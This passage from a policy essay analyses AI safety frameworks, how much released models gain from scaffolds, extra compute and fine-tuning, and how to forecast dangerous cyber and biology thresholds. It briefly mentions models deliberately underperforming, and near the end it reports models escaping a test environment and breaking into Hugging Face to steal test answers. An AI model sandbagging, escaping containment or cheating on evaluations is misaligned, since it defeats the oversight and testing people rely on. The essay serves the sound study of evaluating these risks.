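| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
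| 10 November | Second amendment | Threshold met, because of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The documents in the last two rows were a day apart, and both were accurate. They don't contradict each other, because the system card is about one finished model and the amendment is about where Anthropic's research is heading, which is closest to claim 4. But someone who read only the card would conclude that Anthropic was still below its research threshold, and someone who read only the amendment would conclude the opposite.

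Outsiders can't do much to check the forecast. The amendment doesn't identify the future models, or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. METR had extensive access to internal data for a separate study, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the material METR couldn't share included forecasts for future models. Anthropic had a serious reason, which was to avoid helping other developers speed up. But readers still have to take the forecast on trust, which a written argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

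Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In her summary of METR's findings, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted. She hadn't seen the redacted evidence either. The comparison also differs from the policy's, which uses the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If Cotra is right, what Anthropic said it expected had already happened.

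Meeting the threshold brings in Anthropic's own plans but doesn't oblige the company to stop. The plans include ambitious security research, detailed logs of internal AI development that AI systems check, and finding more ways around its safeguards internally than its outside bug hunters do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met a goal of this last kind for its weapons classifiers in October, ahead of a January 2027 target. But in May, Anthropic (2026) had delayed the first phase of a security project from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on other security work.

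A forecast gives earlier warning only if the duties attached to the threshold also start with the forecast, and one of Anthropic's duties may not. The company must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as a model that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold because of what it expects, but no existing model has crossed it, then on a literal reading the rule doesn't yet apply. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can ask for a review anyway.

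### What the law asks for

The European Union's code of practice, from July 2025, keeps measurable risk tiers and adds much of what supporters of the fourth view want. Companies that sign it must include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability and for improvements after the assessment. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as they explain their assumptions. When they justify a release to the EU's AI Office, they must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

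The code handles forecasts better than "observe or expect" does, because a company reports the tier its model has reached separately from when it expects to reach the next one. Anthropic could have published its November statements in this form without seeming to give two answers to one question. The code's main weakness is that it doesn't fix the size of the margin. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same gap, because it lets OpenAI decide how wide "appropriate safety margins" are.

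California's law, SB 53, requires less. A large developer has to describe its thresholds, how it assesses models against them, and how it reviews those assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't require a safety margin or a forecast of when a model will next cross a threshold. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong probably wouldn't violate it. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the phrase "observe or expect" may not appear in the text it is legally required to follow.

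### Discretion in place of a tripwire

Critics of Anthropic's rewrite mostly object to the promises it dropped. Semafor described the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training above a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new design is based on flexibility.

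Outsiders can catch a company ignoring a fixed threshold much more easily than they can show that its argument about risk is too weak. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good assessment. The policy's public safety goals are "not hard commitments". Mowshowitz also complains, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the August document several times concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

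Anthropic replies that it couldn't responsibly keep the promise alone. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. The old policy was also less binding than people remember, since Anthropic could always revise it and had reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies with authority over every leading developer judge whether each one's argument is good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* narrowly sides with Anthropic, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow. It warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new documents still depend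 largely on self-reporting.

The reply about competition is reasonable, but it justifies only the decision to stop promising a pause, not making the levels vaguer. For each threshold, Anthropic could still publish a dated finding about a model's present abilities, with the supporting test scores, alongside the longer argument. Outsiders could then disprove a finding if it were wrong.

METR's work suggests that outsiders can also check arguments, sometimes in more detail than they could check a level. METR found a miscounted survey answer in one Risk Report and a figure of 1.97 behind another, but only because Anthropic chose to give it access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument about misalignment from the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.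 Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Discretion can also make a company more cautious than its rules require. Version 3.1 spelled out that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy sets no conditions for starting or ending such a voluntary pause, so outsiders can't use it to work out when the releases should resume.

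## How much a finished model can still gain from better elicitation and fine-tuning

In the invented example, better elicitation raised the model's score from 42 to 52, and three months of better tools raised it to 61. If real gains are much smaller, claims 1, 2 and 3 differ less in practice.

### Where the gains come from

The easiest way to improve a finished model's results is to write a better prompt. Adding worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step can improve its answers. Scaffolds and tools let the model search the web, run code and keep notes. More computing power at run time lets it reason for longer, keep working on a task or try again. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Removing refusals reveals skills that safety training had hidden, without adding new ones.

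| Source of gain | Ordinary user | Customer with fine-tuning access | Someone holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffolds and tools | Yes, if the developer lets other software use the model | Yes | Yes |
| More computing at run time | Yes, up to the developer's limits | Yes, up to the developer's limits | Yes, as far as their hardware allows |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, within the developer's rules | Yes, on anything |
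| Removing refusals | Sometimes, in part | Sometimes, in part | Almost completely |

A model can also score too low because it deliberately did badly. Better tools won't necessarily correct for that, and Barnett and Thiergart think fine-tuning might do so only where people can supply examples of the skill.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a maths test and ten more on a coding test may be very different improvements. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C does better once it has a web browser, and a model without the browser would need compute C′ to match the new score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

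C′ / C

One example from Davidson and colleagues is a technique for solving mathematical word problems. A language model writes 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picks one. A model with 6 billion weights using this technique beat one with 175 billion weights without it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would. The fine-tuning took about 0.05% as much compute as the original training, although each answer then took 200 times as much compute to produce.

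Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A single technique equivalent to a 26-fold increase would have exceeded the sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy, but only if it improved the dangerous ability in question. A checker for maths problems, for example, doesn't help with virology. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers, which may have used tests that favoured their own methods. Their estimates for step-by-step prompting were much lower when they used data from different models.

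Developers have since built some of these gains into the models they release. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, looks at early models that reason at length before they answer. On three tests of science and maths, this reasoning improved performance about as much as using ten times more training compute. An attacker can't add the same gain again to a model that already has it, so the 2023 figures probably overstate how much outsiders can still improve a released model.

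*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements after initial training improve efficiency about threefold a year. At a steady rate, efficiency would improve about 1.3-fold in three months, and a sixfold buffer would last about 20 months. But gains are uneven, and one good technique could use up the whole buffer in a week.

### Better scaffolds

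In Barnett and Thiergart's example, GPT-4 Turbo's score at exploiting software flaws rose from 5% to 71% with a new scaffold and no retraining. With several attempts at each flaw, it reached 100%. These are benchmark scores, not determinations under a framework, but a company that had relied on the 5% to report a threshold as "not reached" would have badly underestimated what attackers could do.

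Controlled comparisons usually find smaller gaps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered predictions, then ran five models with three scaffolds each on 139 general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points and that of GPT-5.5 by 6. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

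The 28-point gap should be treated with some caution because it excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The weakest scaffold for Opus also had different tools from the other two, which may partly explain its poor performance. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the scaffolds may have done work that the models would normally do themselves.

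Some of the largest gaps come from using a scaffold that doesn't suit the task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold built for software engineering and 34% with a general-purpose one. A tester who chooses a scaffold carelessly could therefore underestimate a model by 34 points, but the comparison doesn't imply that careful testers do.

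Scaffolds that suit the task often differ little in performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models with METR's simpler, general scaffolds. Neither company's tool gave a significantly longer time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that success rates differed by no more than 8 points, even though some scaffolds used up to 40 times as much text per solved task as others. A better scaffold may therefore make an attack much cheaper without giving the model any new abilities.

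It isn't clear whether scaffolds add less to better models. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on coding tasks, depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The range may have narrowed partly because a model scoring 75% has less room to improve. Starace's result for Opus 4.7, on a different kind of task, suggests that the gains from scaffolds don't shrink as models improve.

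For claim 3, a more worrying possibility is that new models will build scaffolds for old ones. In the 72 runs of *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model worked out the structure of a task once and wrote it into a scaffold for a weaker model. The gains were large and reliable, but they were smaller when the weaker model was more capable, and the scaffolds couldn't replace the reasoning needed for the hardest problems. If this also works for dangerous tasks, each new leading model could make older open models a little more dangerous.

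### More computing at run time

Letting models work for longer has produced some of the largest recent gains, especially in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this working time in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the testing company Irregular, reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers typically allow. When AISI raised its limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million, the models solved another 8% or so of its tasks.

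Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about four and a half doublings, or between 5 and 6 points per doubling, so the next 5 or 6 points would need another 50 million tokens. An average run at AISI's limit cost only about $10, so an ordinary customer could afford several.

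AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect by how long tasks take a person. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was about 14 hours, which is partly an extrapolation because the longest task in AISI's set takes a person 12 hours. A company that tested with the smaller budget could truthfully report 2 hours (claim 1), while an attacker with ten dollars to spend could get a model to complete tasks several times as long (claim 2).

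Outside cybersecurity, the gains vary much more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five other tests.

| Test | Usual limit in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
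| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests gained little, partly because testers already allow large budgets for them. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a spread of 11 points either way. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, which is generous because a real user often can't tell which of several answers to trust.

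That last problem matters a great deal for comparing cybersecurity with biology. Repeated attempts added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they didn't. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, so the model can keep trying. Someone growing a virus may wait days for a result and still not know what went wrong. AISI also finds the strongest gains where a model can check its own work.

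Questions that depend on knowledge also benefit less from longer thinking. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, moving a model from its low to its high thinking setting often raised its score by about as much as the gap between two leading models. For one such increase in the setting, logical reasoning improved about twice as much as world knowledge. GPT-5.4 Pro gained almost nothing from a setting above high.

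Even in cybersecurity and software, more tokens don't always help. METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and its time horizon barely changed. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench security tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget made almost no difference. Hitting the limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure, so testers have to raise it to find out.

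Another objection, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, is that larger tasks take more tokens anyway, just as a longer program takes more typing, so a score that rises with the token budget doesn't necessarily mean that extra thinking has made the model smarter. With a smaller budget, the test may have stopped the model before it could finish. The distinction makes little practical difference for a capability threshold, because an attacker doesn't have to stop at the tester's limit.

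However, the gap may be growing. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher at large token budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A company that keeps the same token limit for each new model could therefore understate each model's abilities by more than the last. Tests of research ability may have a similar problem. The essayist joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that in PaperBench, where AI agents try to replicate research papers, the human comparison group had four times as long as the agents.

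### Fine-tuning an open model

OpenAI studied the worst case for fine-tuning before it released the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused requests, then trained it further for biology and, separately, for cybersecurity with OpenAI's most effective methods.

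In biology, scores rose substantially on several tests. The released model scored zero on written questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer them, while the altered model beat the experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from eliminating refusals and using a web browser. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had prepared training data to address that weakness. Asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

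In cybersecurity, fine-tuning hardly made a difference. After training on 264 security exercises, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the improvement was within the margin of error. Every version scored zero on simulated networks unless it had hints. Other approaches, including a more elaborate scaffold, added at most four points. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or stopped too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those general skills.

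Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was less capable than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, although it did about as well as o3 on a set of external biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this fine-tuning. This is claim 2 applied to an open model, and it was tested with far more effort than most attackers could manage.

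This is still only one study, by a company that wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full ability because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also didn't try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Fine-tuning can improve a model more when its developer did less to bring out its abilities. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), it raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, from 2.0% to 7.7% on a set of security exercises. The rate nearly quadrupled, but the model still failed more than nine times out of ten. A 7.7% success rate is far below a threshold that requires reliable attacks, but the gain could matter if one success in many tries would be enough.

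### How large a margin to leave

For a closed model, the right margin depends mostly on how hard the company tried. If its testers removed refusals, tried several suitable scaffolds and raised the token limit until the score stopped rising, a margin of about 10 points on a 100-point test seems reasonable, because the remaining gaps between good scaffolds are mostly smaller than that. If they used one scaffold and a modest token limit, a margin nearer 30 is safer, given Starace's 28 points and AISI's example of a rise from 5% to 30%. These are rough judgements from tests that mostly measure harmless skills, and the jump from 5% to 71% would have exceeded either margin.

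By this standard, a company couldn't confidently report that the invented model was below the threshold of 60, because both the routine score plus its margin (42 + 30 = 72) and the better score plus its margin (52 + 10 = 62) exceed it. In cybersecurity, a company whose model is still improving at the token limit should raise the limit before settling on a margin. In biology, extra run-time computing will probably add less, but web access and removing refusals can add a lot, so the tests need to include both.

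An open model needs the same starting margin if its developer has already tested a version like the one Wallace and colleagues made, and a larger one if it hasn't. The bigger difference is that an open model's margin has to last for as long as people use the copies. If Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year applied to an old model, the gain would reach 27-fold in three years. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as people add more techniques to the same model, but they didn't have enough data to check. So no fixed margin for an open model is well supported beyond the first few months.

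Most of these studies compare the results of more and less effort on the same model at about the same time, so they measure the gap between claims 1 and 2 but not the later gains in claim 3. GPT-4 Turbo's jump is the closest thing to a measurement of those gains, while Anthropic's 2024 estimate for Claude 3 Opus was a forecast. There is no reliable real figure corresponding to the invented example's gain of 3 points a month.

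The tests are also becoming too easy. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest narrow cyber tasks, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks can't measure how much a larger budget would help. None of the studies covers a model as capable as Astra. A developer could fill part of this gap in the evidence fairly cheaply by retesting last year's model with this year's tools and publishing both scores.

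## Whether the next crossing can be forecast

Retesting old models would show how much they gain after release, but a company that acts on claim 4 has to predict how a model that doesn't exist yet will perform. In the invented example, the developer expected its next model to score 75, against a threshold of 60. How much it should rely on that forecast depends on how wrong its forecasts usually are. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model has a 93% chance of scoring above 60 when the standard deviation is 10 points and a 77% chance when it is 20. Real forecasters have made errors of both sizes, and either probability would justify starting work on safeguards.

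### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to plot past results against their dates and continue the line. For software tasks, METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a result that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes as its starting point. If models can handle tasks of h hours today and the horizon doubles every d months, the trend reaches tasks of H hours after

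d × log₂(H/h) months

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time d, which analysts keep having to revise. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as it reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching eight-hour tasks would require a 30-fold increase, or just under five doublings, which would take 39 months at the older rate and 23 months at the newer one.

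In fact, it took less than a year. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt and with the same token limit. Six tasks are too few to measure the model's time horizon precisely, and the calculation starts from a single model, but even the faster trend put the crossing about a year too late.

The trend in the older data looked stable until two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, departed from it. When AISI left out any one of the earlier models, its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months moved only to between 4.1 and 5.0. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, had found a similar acceleration. It measured a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

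A faster trend also calls for a wider safety buffer. Suppose the threshold is eight-hour tasks and the warning has to come five months ahead. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, the warning should come at about 5.2 hours, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, at 3.8 hours.

### From computing power to scores

A scaling law relates the computing power used in training to the finished model's results. Developers know how much computing power their next model will get, so they can predict its results before training starts. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, requires such predictions. Staff estimate how much computing power would take a model past each threshold and send the chief executive regular forecasts. Before a larger training run, they write a safety case that the new model won't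 pass a threshold for which the company lacks safeguards. An outside organisation must approve the safety case, and training can go no further than it allows.

Outsiders rarely know how much computing power a leading model used, so they need substitutes. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods. Because a test score can't go above 100%, all six use an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

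score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Two of the methods use the release date or the amount of computing power as x, and fit a and b to past models. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, such as a model's average strength across many tests, and use that as x.

Pimpale and colleagues checked the methods on 38 existing models by fitting the curves to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. Predicting the score directly from computing power gave a typical error of 11.9 points, and predicting it directly from the release date gave 12.5. The best method used the release date to predict general ability, then used general ability to predict the score, with an error of 8.2 points. But some of these predictions were for only two months ahead, so they don't show how well the methods work over a year.

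Computing power is still useful for estimating what would happen if its growth slowed. In the model used by *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. But the model rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own algorithms without needing more computing power, so it can't be used to forecast what the research thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic are meant to detect.

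### What forecasters expected of 2025

The third method is to ask people. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 forecasters predicted the best scores on five tests at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was not representative of expert opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their predictions with the actual results. The table adds the trend forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made for January 2026. The lower number in each forecast is for models tested with little elicitation, and the higher number is for models using the best available scaffolds.

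| Test | Score at the time of the survey | Trend forecast | Panel's median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 54% or 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 55% or 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | None | 40% | 40.7% |

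On the four tests scored in percentages, the panel's forecasts were off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 40. Part of that gap comes from OpenAI's o3 model, which raised two of the starting scores soon after the survey opened, but a forecast of no change from the higher scores would still have been off by 30.

The trend forecast did worst on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts, with a score of 1, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 in November 2025. Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.04, and Epoch AI's figure of 1.13 covers five of the seven tasks. The result was inside the interval, but a company can't plan its safeguards around a range of almost eight years. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left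 out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

In cybersecurity, the panel's forecast was 20 points too low and the trend forecast was 16 points too low. Based on the reasons some forecasters gave, Epoch AI thinks they put too much weight on how hard the test seemed and expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. In software, the panel's forecast was 7 points too high. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every test. Because the errors went in both directions, a company can't fix its forecasts by adding the same margin to all of them.

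How accurate a forecast looks can also depend on which version people check. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that the time horizon for coding had grown 1.04 times as fast as in the central version of its April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph it first published, which contained an error.

### From a score to a crossing

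Even if a company had correctly forecast a score of 82% on Cybench, it still wouldn't have known whether its next model would cross a threshold. Cybench consists of competition exercises, while OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks on well-protected real systems. AISI acknowledges the same gap, writing that its trend doesn't show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold".

In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart set out what a company must assume to bridge the gap. The tests must be good stand-ins for the precursor skills, and the dangerous ability must depend on those skills. The precursors must also appear early enough, in terms of computing power, for testers to catch them. Finally, the company must keep track of everything that makes models more capable. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts show how the last assumption can fail, since the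 forecasts tracked release dates and general ability while developers were finding a new source of gains in longer reasoning.

A panel can skip some of these steps because the organisers can ask directly whether a company will announce a crossing. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels in 2025 under the trial version of its framework. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity rising from low to medium, 65% for model autonomy doing the same, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rising from medium to high. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. Answering 50% to every question would have scored slightly better than the panel, but three questions are far too few to judge the panel by.

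Those questions were partly about OpenAI's behaviour. To get the weapons question right, forecasters had to guess both what the models would be able to do and how much doubt OpenAI would accept before treating a model as High. A fourth question, about persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

Companies can see their unfinished models, which gives them an advantage in forecasting over any outside panel. In June 2025, OpenAI said its models were approaching the High level in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The next month, it treated ChatGPT agent as High. Its November 2025 forecast about reaching High in cybersecurity came true within three months.

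Both notices were right, but they would have been hard to prove wrong because neither gave a probability or a date. OpenAI also made the later determinations itself. Its August 2026 notice that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra relied instead on a few days of tests on that model, so it warned outsiders before the release but didn't forecast the capabilities of a model that had yet to be trained.

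### From no successes to nothing but successes

Cybersecurity in 2026 is the best available test of whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, gave the network many of the defences that experts recommend, and did not deliberately leave a way in.

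GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy cyber range. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models then succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

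The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But AISI had also switched off the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, so their absence can't explain the difference between the models.

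The same change of model looks less abrupt on a test with more gradations. The testing company Irregular gave both models 226 challenges of varying difficulty, based on real systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is still a very large gain, but a forecaster watching this test would have seen that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve some of the challenges.

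Some of the difference comes from how the chances of success at each step combine over a long attack. Suppose a model is equally reliable at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and one failed step ends the attack. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack in about 3% of runs. At 98% per step, it completes the attack in 52% of runs, and at 99.5%, in 85%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden jump in completed attacks, though these figures are only an illustration because real models can retry a failed step.

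A pass-or-fail result also hides progress once models start to pass. Both Astra models had perfect records on Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 hours between the two models, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. A forecaster can plot these declines, which would also matter to an attacker.

The Critical threshold concerns whole attacks, so a sudden rise in completed attacks matters even if the model's separate skills improved smoothly. A company can forecast the rise by measuring how reliably the model performs each step and calculating how likely it is to complete the whole attack. DeepMind's two sets of challenges for Gemini 3 Pro would have suited this calculation.

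### The step-change objection

In biology, the danger is harder to break into measurable steps. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 by giving expert teams 16 hours with the model on difficult scientific projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model kept making subtle errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new a minor variation was. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for help with new weapons.

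Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that conclusion but expected it to stop being true at some point, when someone finds a way around the models' weaknesses and there is a step change. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", he wrote. He also complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

The results he was discussing show how this could happen. The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, while feasibility stayed low. If poor judgement is holding the model back, the time saved can keep rising for years without making the model much more dangerous. An advance that fixed the judgement would then make all the accumulated speed and knowledge useful at once. Extending the trend in time saved would not help predict when that will happen. Barnett and Thiergart also think a single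 advance of this kind could make a precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together.

The best reply is that a company can't avoid making a forecast. If it starts work on safeguards only after a crossing, it is in effect forecasting no change. That forecast would have been wrong on all five of the survey's tests and on all three of the OpenAI risk levels that got an answer. On the four tests scored in percentages, its error would have been roughly three or four times the panel's. A forecast is useful if it leads the company to start early enough, even if it gets the month wrong.

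That reply works better for ordinary progress than for rare jumps, because one year of test scores provides little evidence about them. But large surprises haven't been rare in cybersecurity. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trend in the first half of 2026, and the Astra models beat Zero Energy before the end of it. A company setting a safety buffer for cyber abilities should therefore plan for a gain as large as the biggest recent one, not the average. Biology has no comparable record, so Mowshowitz's objection has more force there.

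## What each reading does to the timing of safeguards

A forecast that is wrong by three months doesn't matter if the safeguards are ready anyway. Otherwise, the damage depends on whether the model is still being trained during those months or is already being used by the company's own staff or the public. OpenAI's Astra is the best case to study because the company wrote its rules in advance and published dated statements along the way.

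### From "cannot rule out" to release

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system escaped a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the security test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that several experts thought this already met OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it agreed. Astra had no part in the incident, and its test results came in a few weeks later.

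| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding on Astra in cybersecurity | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
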